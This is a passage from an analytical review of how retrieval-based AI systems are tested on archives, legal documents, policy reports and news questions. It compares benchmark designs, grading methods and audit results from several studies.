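The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library, which has about 300,000 records in its system, relies on people to correct transcriptions later. As Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Living Library*, archivists can edit a transcription beside the image of the page, and the software keeps the original version and a log of every change. But records become searchable before anyone has reviewed them. GPT-4.1, the model the library uses, had a word error rate of about 10 per cent on a sample of handwritten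 and typed documents.

Wang and colleagues consider text with errors good enough for search because software converts it into numbers close to those for the correct text. That is reasonable for finding a letter but less reassuring for answering questions from one, since "Liuva 11" and "Liuva II" would presumably also be close, even though the first gets the name wrong.

### Why counting questions defeat passage search

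Suppose a teacher asks how many protected sites a county has, and the official catalogue lists 240, each in its own row. A passage search might give the model only the 20 rows most similar to the question. The model can count those, but it doesn't receive the other 220, and no row contains the total.

HistoRAG therefore also stores the region's heritage catalogues, which contain 20,312 records, in a database. For a counting question, the model writes a database query, and the database counts every matching row. The query has to use the catalogues' own labels, so the model's instructions list the catalogue names and the most common levels of protection. If the query fails, the model receives the error message and can try once more.

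A third store, called a graph, holds links between people, places, organisations and events, and records the page each link came from. It is meant for questions that need information from two volumes, for example when one book names a soldier's unit and another describes where the unit fought. The model selects which of the three stores to use for each question.

Duan and Guo prepared 516 questions and used 166 to adjust the system and 350 to test it. Every design used the model Qwen3.8-27B to write the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

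| Type of question | Number | Model memory | Keyword search | HistoRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and lists from the catalogues | 106 | 4.7 | 54.7 | 92.5 |
| Single facts | 145 | 13.1 | 91.7 | 86.9 |
| Dates and times | 31 | 9.7 | 87.1 | 96.8 |
| Joining two volumes | 68 | 4.4 | 29.4 | 48.5 |
| All | 350 | 8.6 | 68.0 | 82.0 |

The low scores for model memory suggest that the model's training text included little of this material, or that the model had not retained it. HistoRAG answered 49 more questions correctly than keyword search did, and counts and lists account for 40 of these. It answered seven fewer single-fact questions correctly. Without the catalogue questions, its lead shrinks to 77.5 per cent against 73.8. An archive without catalogues might therefore gain little from HistoRAG, unless its users often ask questions that require combining information from two volumes.

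Accuracy depended on choosing a store for each question as well as on having three stores. When the system sent every question to all three, accuracy on the two-volume questions fell by 16.1 percentage points because catalogue rows and facts from the graph displaced the passages containing the answer.

The test probably overstates HistoRAG's accuracy. Duan and Guo computed the expected counts with database queries, so a record the system had mistakenly dropped or merged might also be missing from the expected answer. They made the two-volume questions from pairs of passages that mention the same name in their own graph. The questions on single facts came from the transcribed passages, and a model checked them against the same text, so a transcription error such as "Liuva 11" would also appear in the expected answer.

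HistoRAG gives a volume and page for each fact from the books, and Duan and Guo present this as its main benefit for teachers. They scored whether the answers matched the expected ones, using a model judge and, for counts, an exact match. They did not measure whether the cited pages supported the answers, so a right answer with the wrong page number would count towards the 82 per cent correctness rate.

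### Scoring the search separately from the answer

A correct answer does not show that the system found the right source, because the model may have produced the answer from its training data. Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026) argue in *TRACE* that finding sources is a scholarly task in its own right and needs a separate score. However good the answer is, a historian must be able to inspect and cite the document.

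One test uses 3,386 French documents from 1887: parliamentary debates and issues of two Paris newspapers with different politics. Each of the 1,752 questions comes with a list of the documents it requires. The main score is the share of those documents that appear in a system's first ten results, so nobody has to judge an answer.

In their system, a model splits the question into parts and searches either the debates or one of the newspapers for each part. It reads the results and accepts, rejects or sets aside each passage, giving a short reason for each one it accepts. When it has seen more evidence, it reconsiders the passages it set aside. The final list starts with the documents it accepted for the most parts of the question.

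Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TRACE found 86 per cent of the right documents, while search by meaning found 73 per cent and keyword search 64 per cent. The gap was widest on questions that compare how different sources treated a subject, where the three methods found 67, 30 and 18 per cent.

Scoring the search also shows where it fails, which a score for the final answer would not. Of the right documents that TRACE missed, 37 per cent never turned up in any search. Another 37 per cent turned up but the model rejected them as irrelevant, so a better search engine would not have helped with those.

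The model accepted an average of seven documents per question, and about 39 per cent of these were on the list of correct documents. As in Chaganti's test, some of the rest may be just as suitable. Each question cost about two cents and took nearly three minutes of model time. Researchers at six institutions have had access to TRACE since March 2026, but Bian and colleagues have not yet measured whether it saves the researchers work or makes them trust the results more.

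Designs that work on one collection may not work on another. In HistoRAG, adding the graph raised accuracy on two-volume questions from 26.5 to 48.5 per cent. Bian and colleagues tried two other graph-based systems on the French documents, and each found about as many of the right documents as search by meaning alone. OCR errors may have damaged the links in these graphs. Duan and Guo also used their own graph to create the two-volume questions, which may explain part of the difference.

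Results for ordinary search conflict as well. Keyword search did slightly better than search by meaning in Lausanne and much better in HistoRAG, where it led to 68 per cent correct answers against 46 per cent for search by meaning, but it did worse on the French documents. Combining the two helped in Lausanne and on the French documents, but in HistoRAG it led to 59 per cent correct answers, fewer than keyword search alone. An archive therefore has to test a search method on its own material before relying on it.

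### Prepared answers and generated ones

Aydin and colleagues tested a more cautious design for Lighthouse, their chatbot for civil rights archives. One version is a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, further trained on the papers of the newspaper publisher John McCray. It can attempt any question but cites nothing. Another matches the user's question to a stored one and returns the answer people prepared for it, with sources. A hybrid drafts an answer with a general version of Llama but switches to the stored answers if the question contains sensitive terms or the draft seems unreliable.

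On 50 factual questions, the version with stored answers did best, followed by the hybrid and then the model trained on McCray's papers. Two versions of Llama without that training came last. On ten interpretive questions, the version with stored answers and the hybrid again did well, but the general Llama beat the model trained on the papers.

The stored answers were almost certain to succeed, because the team had set up that version with the same collection of questions that the test drew on. The result shows that looking up a prepared answer works, but not how Lighthouse would handle a new question. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that the stored answers don't help with questions nobody has anticipated.

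The rest of the ranking depends heavily on the method of marking. Software compared each answer with the expected wording using six formulas, one of which was word overlap. If the expected answer to a question about who ran a newspaper is "John McCray", the correct reply "John McCray ran the Lighthouse and Informer from 1938 to 1954" scores 18 per cent on word overlap, because 2 of the 11 different words across the two answers appear in both. The wrong reply "John Smith" scores 33 per cent, because 1 of 3 does.

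Aydin and colleagues suggest that the general Llama scored low on factual questions because its answers were long. Its better result on interpretation may also reflect style, since the expected answers there were full sentences. None of the six formulas accounts for citations, although citations are the main advantage of the stored answers.

### Trials in working libraries

The Roosevelt library offers its collection to the public through Campfire, a chat service for people doing research, and Talk to TR, a life-size digital Roosevelt that answers visitors aloud in the first person. Close to 5,000 people used Talk to TR in its first two weeks, in July 2026. Talk to TR draws only on records that curators have reviewed, while Campfire's index also contains unreviewed ones. Researchers therefore have more reason than museum visitors to check a transcription against the page.

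Wang and colleagues measured how quickly the figure replies (2.8 seconds on average, over 457 completed answers) but not how faithful the replies are to the record. They list faithfulness as unresolved and say that settling it would require people to systematically compare replies with their sources.

The design makes that comparison unusually difficult. When a visitor asks about something modern, the system looks for a parallel in Roosevelt's life. In an example about social media, it found passages on his use of the presidency to address the public directly, and the figure replied, "In my day the newspapers were my bully pulpit". The sources may support the parallel, but Roosevelt never spoke the sentence, so it would fail the "according to" test as a quotation. Notices tell visitors that AI generates the replies.

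Corey Davis, a librarian at the University of Victoria in Canada, tried WARC-GPT, a free Harvard tool that answers questions from archived web pages and lists its sources. For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Web Archives* (2025), Davis used thousands of pages from a fan website about the animated series *Bob's Burgers*, which Davis knew well enough to notice subtle errors. With its standard settings, the tool stored menus, scripts and repeated text along with the articles. It took more than a week to process the pages, and many of its answers were incomplete. In an earlier report on the project, *Unlocking Web Archives* (2025), Davis wrote that some answers were plausible but made up.

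Davis then built a system that kept only the main text of each page. The index shrank from about 10 gigabytes to 240 megabytes, and processing took a few hours. Both systems handled simple questions well, but the new one was better at finding a detail buried in a single page. Its model was also instructed not to guess, and it often replied that it could not find the information.

Cleaner text is a plausible reason for the improvement, but Davis changed other things too. The new system used GPT-4, while WARC-GPT uses free models by default. Davis also downloaded the pages again from the live website instead of cleaning the archived copies. A library could not do this for websites that have disappeared, which are the ones people most need a web archive for.

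### Who set the questions and who marked the answers

| Test | Who wrote the questions | How the results were marked | Questions with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HistoRAG, Duan and Guo | Mostly a language model | A model judge, and exact match for counts | None described |
| Lausanne newspapers, Konstantinidis and colleagues | The research team | GPT-4o-mini and similarity scores | 5 of 384, with no separate result |
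| Lighthouse, Aydin and colleagues | The project team | Similarity of wording | None described |
| TRACE, Bian and colleagues | Software, with checks by a historian | A list of the right documents | None, since every question has such a list |
| WARC-GPT, Davis | Davis | Davis's own judgement | No count |

None of these tests measured how often the cited page supports the answer, although most of the systems provide citations as a reason to trust their answers. The citation recall and precision measures that researchers use for web search would also suit archives, but someone would have to read the cited pages to apply them.

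In *Quid est VERITAS?*, Bassanini, Biancardi and colleagues (2026) describe a small demonstration using a 1,688-page edition of Bernardino Corio's Renaissance history of Milan. They transcribed the edition, and in a sample of 100 pages, 1.1 per cent of the words were wrong, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Historians then wrote questions for a RAG system running on GLM-4.7-Flash, and the paper discusses three of the answers.

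One question asked which epidemics Corio recorded and how people tried to limit contagion. The answer described outbreaks in 1450 and 1485 and mentioned flight to the countryside, but it also included the Emperor Henry VII's obligation to maintain bridges and roads. Henry died in 1313, and road repairs are not an obvious measure against plague, so this looks like an irrelevant passage that the model included by mistake. Bassanini and colleagues nevertheless treat the account of these measures as correct, though they state that nobody has systematically validated the answers. The mistake occurred even though the transcription was nearly perfect, and a checker who only asked whether Corio mentions the obligation would have missed it.

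The tests are weakest on questions that the archive cannot answer. If the Lausanne system had invented a reply to all five of its unanswerable questions, its average score would have fallen by at most 1.3 points. Researchers could easily create many more such questions. Bian and colleagues, for example, already know which documents each of their questions requires, so they could remove those documents, check that no others contain the answer, and see whether a system abstains or answers anyway.

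## Tests in which the system is given a fixed set of documents

When a system built on an archive gives a wrong answer, the cause may be a scanning error, a failed search, a model error or a gap in the collection. Researchers can rule out some of these causes by choosing the documents themselves. If the documents are in clean text and few enough to read in full, a checker can establish that none of them supports a statement.

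Some of these tests supply hundreds of documents, and the system must find the relevant ones. Others put all the material in the prompt, so errors can come only from how the system reads it or writes the answer. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in LIT-RAGBench, which tests whether a model can combine passages, reason in several steps, interpret tables and abstain when the evidence is missing. Roig (2025) starts with a list of facts and generates the documents from it, so software can mark the answers exactly, without a model judge. Roig tested 33 models this way and found that many could not make good use of inputs as long as their developers advertise. Generated documents probably suit questions about dates and amounts better than questions about who believed what, which caused most of the problems when researchers used real documents.

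### Three tools and 300 documents about TikTok

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave three products a task like a reporter's in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. They collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. In July 2025 they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google product for asking questions about one's own documents, and in August they tested ChatGPT with GPT-5. ChatGPT and NotebookLM search uploaded documents for relevant parts. Gemini received the full text in its prompt, about 923,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the whole collection.

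The five questions ranged from a very broad one about the dominant arguments for a ban to a very specific one that required a point-by-point account of the arguments in one Supreme Court decision, with page numbers for the testimony. Each product answered every question with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. One of the researchers then checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

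| Product | Answers | Answers with an error | Errors per flawed answer | Errors per answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 | 1.6 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 | 0.4 |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the counts for ChatGPT and Gemini, but its description of the method fits the table. The last column follows from the others.)

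ChatGPT and Gemini gave flawed answers about equally often, but Gemini made well over twice as many errors per answer. ChatGPT made about as many errors per answer as NotebookLM, although ChatGPT never had to handle all 300 documents.

Hagar and colleagues think NotebookLM did best because it cites its sources, and they advise newsrooms to prefer products that enforce attribution. That may be good advice, but 40 answers are weak evidence for it. If the 12 flawed answers had fallen among the 40 at random, NotebookLM would have had two or fewer of them about 7 per cent of the time. The products also differ in their models and in how they handle documents, so the study can't isolate the effect of citations.

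Half of ChatGPT's flawed answers and half of Gemini's came from a single question, which asked for the similarities or differences between the Supreme Court decision and a *Washington Post* article. Both products made errors on it however many documents they had. The decision and the article were in every sample, so too much other material does not explain the failures with only ten documents. Neither text makes the comparison, so the model had to supply the interpretation.

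### Interpretations that the documents do not support

Most of the errors were interpretations that the text did not support. The products described an article as written for a general audience, or a filing as intended for lawyers, when nothing in the text said so. They also presented opinions as facts, such as a senator's view about the dangers of TikTok, expressed at a hearing. Sometimes a product hedged with a phrase such as "is seen as" but did not say who held that view.

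In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American lawmakers' reciprocal response to Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited. The explanation sounds reasonable because China does block many American apps, so a reporter in a hurry could easily miss the error.

Hagar and colleagues rated half of the errors as "moderate" and 14 per cent as "alarming", meaning fundamentally distorted or completely fabricated. They conclude that models invent interpretations rather than facts. This holds for names and numbers, which the products generally got right, but not for quotations. Several of the errors contained fabricated quotations, which for a journalist are at least as serious as wrong numbers.

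The researchers borrowed an error classification scheme with categories such as wrong numbers and dates, but nearly all the errors they found fell under "miscellaneous". A checker who looked only for wrong names and dates would have passed most of these answers. The researchers suggest adding one category for unsupported descriptions of a source or its audience and another for lost attribution.

Some of these errors are debatable. Many readers would accept that a court filing is intended for lawyers, and under the "according to" test that could count as a fair inference. The senator's opinion is a much clearer error. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell how many of the errors a second person would have marked.

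### Partly true claims about policy reports

RAND, an American research institute, tested whether systems could recognise overstated claims about its own reports. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave them claims about the reports and asked how well each report supported the claim. The systems chose one of six categories rather than writing answers.

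Anne Corrie's letter illustrates five of the categories. "The harbour wall gave way on a Tuesday" is explicitly true, and "The wall fell on 1 March 1887" is true by inference. "The collapse took two boats and drowned two fishermen" is partly true. "Corrie borrowed four pounds from Mrs Dunn" contradicts the letter, and "The harbour reopened in June" has no support in it. The sixth category is for subjects on which a report presents conflicting positions. The letter would do this if Corrie had added that the surveyor blamed the sea.

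Abdurahaman and colleagues at RAND tested three designs: ordinary RAG; GraphRAG, which adds a graph, much as HistoRAG does; and a long-context design, which puts much more of the text in the prompt. Overall accuracy was between 48 and 54 per cent. The researchers conclude that such systems may need modification and more testing before they can reliably support high-stakes policy work.

*The Mirage of Grounded AI*, an article on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, reports that accuracy rose to between 75 and 80 per cent when the six categories were reduced to true or false. It also gives separate scores of 48 per cent for RAG, 54 for GraphRAG and 53 for long context. ChatGPT-5.5 wrote the article, and RAND's summary confirms only the overall range of 48 to 54 per cent. The other figures are plausible, but they rest on a chatbot's account of the report, so the full report would be a better source for quoting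 them.

Scores were bound to improve somewhat, because confusing two categories no longer counts as an error once they are merged. For example, a system that mistakes an inferred truth for an explicit one is wrong on the six-way scale but right on the two-way scale. If the figures are accurate, around half of the systems' mistakes were of this kind. Random guessing also improves, from 17 per cent correct with six equally common categories to 50 per cent with two.

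Partly true claims are also hard to classify because a system may have to check every item in a list against the same condition, and a single mistake can lead it to choose the wrong category. In an example from the newsletter, a claim listed several effects of stress on teachers and said that all of them had increased by a statistically significant amount. An expert rated it partly true because the report did not describe the increase in "difficulty coping" as significant, but GraphRAG rated it true. A system that judges each part of a claim correctly 90 per cent of the time will get all the parts of a four-part claim right only 66 per cent of the time.

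Misreading the text probably matters at least as much as the search missing the passage with the crucial qualification, because the long-context design received far more of the text and did about as well as the others. The scores are too close to show which design is best. According to Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, the 240 claims came from 14 reports, which gives each score a margin of error of about six points either way.

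The newsletter also notes that RAND relied on individual experts' ratings and did not measure how often two experts would choose the same category. Some disagreement is likely, because deciding whether a truth is explicit or inferred takes judgement. That disagreement would limit how high any system could score. RAND's summary does not name the models used in the three designs. It recommends trying newer reasoning models, so the results may understate what a leading model could do in late 2026.

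Abdurahaman and colleagues had a model draft the claims for their test, but it struggled to write complex ones, and the experts had to refine or correct many of its drafts. Researchers who let a model write all or most of their test questions, as some of those testing archive systems did, may therefore be making their tests easier than they realise.

Fact-checkers also use graded scales. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that tested whether 15 models could predict the ratings the website PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims, on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". PolitiFact's ratings are about correctness and RAND's are about support, but on either scale a system can be roughly right and still choose the wrong label.

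### FACTS Grounding

The newsroom and RAND studies are small and hard to repeat on new models. Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, a standard test with 1,719 examples. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to use only that document, and a request to summarise it, rewrite it or answer a question about it. Language models then judge whether the document supports the answer.

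The table gives some of the scores that *The FACTS Leaderboard* reported in December 2025 for the second version of the test. The paper covered 15 models, all older than the strongest models of December 2026.

| Model | Answers judged acceptable (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
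| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

Some newer models scored lower on grounding than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it did much better on questions answered from memory and from search. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5.

One unsupported claim is enough to fail a whole answer, so these scores do not mean that a quarter or more of what the models wrote was unsupported. An answer with 20 claims, each with a 98 per cent chance of being grounded, will pass 67 per cent of the time. The newsroom study counted in the same way, and 60 per cent of the answers it collected from GPT-5 and from Gemini 2.5 Pro had no errors, not far below those models' scores here.

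### How much of the score comes from the judges

The current judges are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a model's score is the average of their verdicts. The test uses two judges from different companies because models tend to favour their own answers. Both judges were also tested, and GPT-5 came third and Gemini 2.5 Flash second.

A bigger problem is that the judges are often wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compared their verdicts with people's ratings of 320 answers. Its published rates imply that people found 252 of the answers grounded and 68 ungrounded. GPT-5 correctly failed 46 of the ungrounded answers but wrongly failed 69 of the grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly failed 33 and wrongly failed 42.

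If the judges made errors at these rates on every model's answers, a model that never went beyond its document would score 78 per cent, and one that went beyond it in every answer would still score 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2 would be close to the highest possible score. But o3 scored 36.2, which is below that minimum, so evidently the rates vary or something else lowers some scores. One possible cause is that evasive answers also fail, even when they are grounded.

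The first version of the test had more lenient judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught only 10, 20 and 19 of the same 68 ungrounded answers. By the same calculation, scores on that version could range only from about 76 to 89 per cent. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a web page that tracks published scores, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8 per cent, over 13 points above its score on the second version. The questions were the same, so the difference comes mainly from the judges, and readers need to know which version a score comes from to interpret it.

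Models that judge answers may do so better when shown how people marked similar answers. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a model judge that uses a pool of errors marked by human annotators. FaithJudge supports a leaderboard from Vectara, a company that also ranks models by how faithfully they summarise articles it supplies.

### What a supplied-text test rewards

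A model can most easily avoid unsupported claims by making hardly any claims, so FACTS Grounding fails answers that do not properly address the request. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell cannot pass by replying that the company "faced challenges in Q3". But this check gives the whole answer a single pass or fail, so a summary that covers most of the main points but omits an important qualification could still pass.

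The question writers were also told to avoid anything that required expert knowledge, mathematical or logical reasoning, or analysis of an author's tone or intent. This makes the answers easier to judge, but it leaves out much of what reporters and historians want to know. The judges should still fail a model that volunteers an unsupported remark about a document's purpose, but the questions seldom ask for such remarks. In the newsroom study, a request for interpretation led ChatGPT and Gemini to make errors.

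Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tests abstention by asking for a figure that the supplied document does not contain and counting how often a model avoids making up evidence for it. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 succeeded 98.1 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4 per cent. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, never failed in 204 questions. This is a clear improvement on the models that Joren and Zhang tested in 2024, which often gave a wrong answer when their passages were insufficient. However, a missing number is fairly easy to notice. It may be harder for a model to recognise that a document describes a decision without giving the reason for it.

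Users also ask questions that contain mistakes. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM RAG Deployment* (2026) tested Apertus, an openly available Swiss model, with questions that contained false assumptions. Apertus accepted 92.7 per cent of them. Some of those questions may have been too hard for it, but it still accepted 53.3 per cent of the false assumptions where it had correctly answered the same question with a true assumption. If a user asked why Anne Corrie borrowed money from Mrs Dunn, such a model might well give a reason instead of pointing out that Corrie was the lender.

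As in the Lighthouse tests, similarity to a reference answer was a poor indicator of correctness. Apertus's answers were as close in meaning to the reference answers as GPT-5's were, but its accuracy was 15 to 27 percentage points lower because it attached retrieved facts to the wrong things.

### Who chose the documents

In all of these tests, someone chose the documents before the system received a question. That makes errors easier to trace, but it leaves out finding sources, which is one of the hardest parts of research.

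The broadest question in the newsroom study was about the dominant arguments for banning TikTok. In one condition, the products had ten documents, eight of them chosen at random. A sample that small would probably not include any of the five academic papers. An answer could be faithful to all ten documents and still be wrong about which arguments dominated the debate. Another question called for a summary based on the "top 5 comprehensive documents", so the product had to choose the five. The researchers marked what the answers said, but not whether the choice was sensible.

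An answer can also match its source but be out of date. The *Washington Post* article in the comparison question came out on 9 January 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled on 17 January, so an answer based on the article alone could be fully grounded and still miss the ruling. FACTS Grounding cannot detect this problem, because each request comes with its own material and an instruction to ignore everything else. Abdurahaman and colleagues recommend extending RAND's test to claims that draw on several reports, so that it covers recommendations that change over time and conflicts between sources.

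A reporter who uploads court filings to NotebookLM is in much the same position as these researchers. The reporter knows which documents the system has been given and may have some idea of what is missing. Someone who uses a chatbot with web search instead lets the system choose the documents.

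## Audits of public chatbots by journalists, lawyers and librarians

Most people let a public chatbot find its own sources. To measure how well this works, researchers ask the chatbots questions and have people grade the answers. When Liu and colleagues did this in early 2023, they found that the search chatbots' citations fully supported only about half of their sentences. Since then, journalists, fact-checkers, legal scholars and medical librarians have run audits in their own fields. These specialists can catch errors that an annotator with only the cited page would miss, but each group defines errors differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

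### Thirty news questions in 14 languages

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the project with the BBC, and they published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have long since surpassed both.

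The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who graded the 2,709 answers. They checked whether each answer was accurate (including its quotations), whether its sources supported its claims, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added a slant to the broadcaster's reporting, and whether it gave a non-expert enough context. On each criterion, they rated the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

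These criteria cover nearly every type of error in the Penmouth table. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini linked to pages that did not exist. ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but cited a Swiss article that described the EU as reluctant to criticise Hungary. Perplexity was asked about the Georgian broadcaster's coverage of Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute. It found no coverage and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made the salute.

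Some of the errors would have passed a simple comparison with the source. Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a 2006 BBC article that may well have supported the claim when it came out. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but ChatGPT omitted the source's explanation that researchers had investigated only 29 of the events in detail.

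Overall, 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue. The table gives the percentage with each kind of significant issue. Some of these percentages are calculated from the counts in the report's appendix.

| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context | Quotations (answers with quotations only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 | 23 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 | 10 | 11 |
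| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| All four | 45 | 31 | 17 | 14 | 12 |

(The widely quoted figure of 20 per cent for accuracy combines factual errors with inaccurate quotations.)

### What the 45 per cent includes

Gemini greatly raised the average. Without it, about 34 per cent of the answers had a significant issue and 18 per cent had a significant sourcing issue. But Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, so its 76 per cent does not mean that three-quarters of its answers were false.

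This is because the broadcasters counted answers with no link to a specific page as sourcing issues, and 42 per cent of Gemini's answers had no such link. These answers may be true, but the reader can't check them. Citation precision, by contrast, can't be measured for an answer without citations.

The wording of the questions may also have hurt Gemini's results. Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", because the broadcasters wanted to learn how the assistants treated their journalism. Gemini made an incorrect or uncheckable statement about its sources in 54 per cent of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4 per cent. Typically, Gemini wrote "according to" the broadcaster but gave no link, or linked to somebody else's website. The EBU and BBC suggest that it was following the request only in its wording. People who don't name a preferred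 source might see fewer of these statements.

The organisers took the questions from real searches rather than designing them to trick the assistants, and they favoured subjects that most of the broadcasters had covered. They had to settle the list well in advance, so it left out many breaking stories, which the assistants are known to handle badly. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies' software from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. In these respects, the test was easier for the assistants than ordinary use.

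The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. When asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, chatbots gave answers with a significant issue other than sourcing 9 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. An audit made up of questions like the first would have produced a much lower overall rate.

A more lenient group of journalists would have found fewer significant issues. A further 36 per cent of answers had only minor issues, so the result depended heavily on how graders distinguished "some" from "significant" issues. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another. Each set had only about 120 answers, but chance would usually move a result by no more than about nine points. The rest of the gap could come from the language, the amount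 of material online or the strictness of the graders. Each broadcaster graded only its own set, so the data cannot separate these causes, and the report gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. Project teams rechecked every significant issue, which would have removed some unjustified marks but was less likely to reveal errors that a journalist had missed.

### The broadcasters' interest in the result

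The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the outcome. The report's foreword calls for more control over how AI companies use publishers' work and urges regulators to consider the prominence of public broadcasters' news. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is among the media companies suing OpenAI. In July 2026, the EBU asked a United Nations forum to recognise public broadcasters as a "trust anchor". Advanced Television's account of the event, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), quotes the 45 per cent figure, which suggests that the EBU had no newer results by then.

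The broadcasters' stake in the result probably did not create the main findings. Graders did not know which assistant they were marking, and the report reproduces many of the faulty answers, so readers can judge them. The criterion closest to the broadcasters' own concerns was slant in claims attributed to their journalism, and graders found significant issues with it in only 6 per cent of the relevant answers. The stake is more likely to have affected borderline cases, such as whether a vague "according to Radio France" was a minor fault or a serious one.

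The report includes no replies from the four companies. Reuters asked them for comment when the report came out, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

Results improved somewhat over time. The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024, and the share of its own answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent of 362 in that round to 37 per cent of 237 in the later one. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. But the questions had changed, and the later set probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which would have made it easier. On the other hand, the BBC had used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in 2024 and free ones in 2025, so the real improvement could be larger than measured.

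Such audits are slow, and some of the journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. By the time the report appeared in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

### Finding an article from an excerpt

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave chatbots a task whose answers were much easier to judge. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave the excerpts to eight search tools and asked for each article's headline, original publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini and two versions of xAI's Grok.

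They labelled answers "correct", "correct but incomplete", "partially incorrect" or "completely incorrect", with separate labels for cases where the tool gave no information or the publisher blocked the tool's software. The errors they counted were therefore misidentified articles and bad links. They did not test whether a tool could accurately report what an article said.

Together, the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries incorrectly. Columbia Journalism Review reported error rates of 37 per cent for Perplexity and 94 per cent for Grok 3, which was then in beta. Some tools made up links, and others cited copies of articles on other websites. Licensing deals between AI companies and publishers did not guarantee accurate citations.

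A tool's ranking can depend on how one counts the questions it declined. Copilot declined 104 of its 200 queries. Of the 96 answers it gave, 16 were completely correct, 14 were partly correct and 66 were completely incorrect, according to the technology site TechSpot, which calls this roughly 70 per cent inaccurate. That figure is the right one for judging whether to trust an answer Copilot has already given. Across all 200 queries, though, Copilot was completely incorrect on 33 per cent and completely correct on 8 per cent, compared with 57 and 28 per cent for ChatGPT. Copilot gave fewer completely incorrect answers than ChatGPT mostly because it declined more queries.

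Paid chatbots gave more confidently incorrect answers than free ones, but TechSpot reports that Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 also answered slightly more queries correctly than their free counterparts. A tool that attempts more questions can give more of both correct and incorrect answers, which helps explain these results.

Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. The task was therefore possible, which makes the chatbots' failures harder to excuse. But the results don't allow a fair comparison between chatbots and Google, because they excluded every excerpt on which Google failed.

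Asking a chatbot where a paragraph came from is also unusual. People more often ask what happened, and a tool that is poor at matching exact wording might still cite suitable articles for such questions. Some of the faults matter more to publishers than to readers. When a tool cited a syndicated copy, it had found the right text, but the publisher that paid for the reporting lost the credit and the visit. The grading is hard to bias, however, because each excerpt came from a known article.

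### The same questions every day for ten weeks

A chatbot that answers a question correctly six days out of seven has an 86 per cent chance of appearing reliable to an auditor who asks that question only once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and published the first results in 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff graded the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

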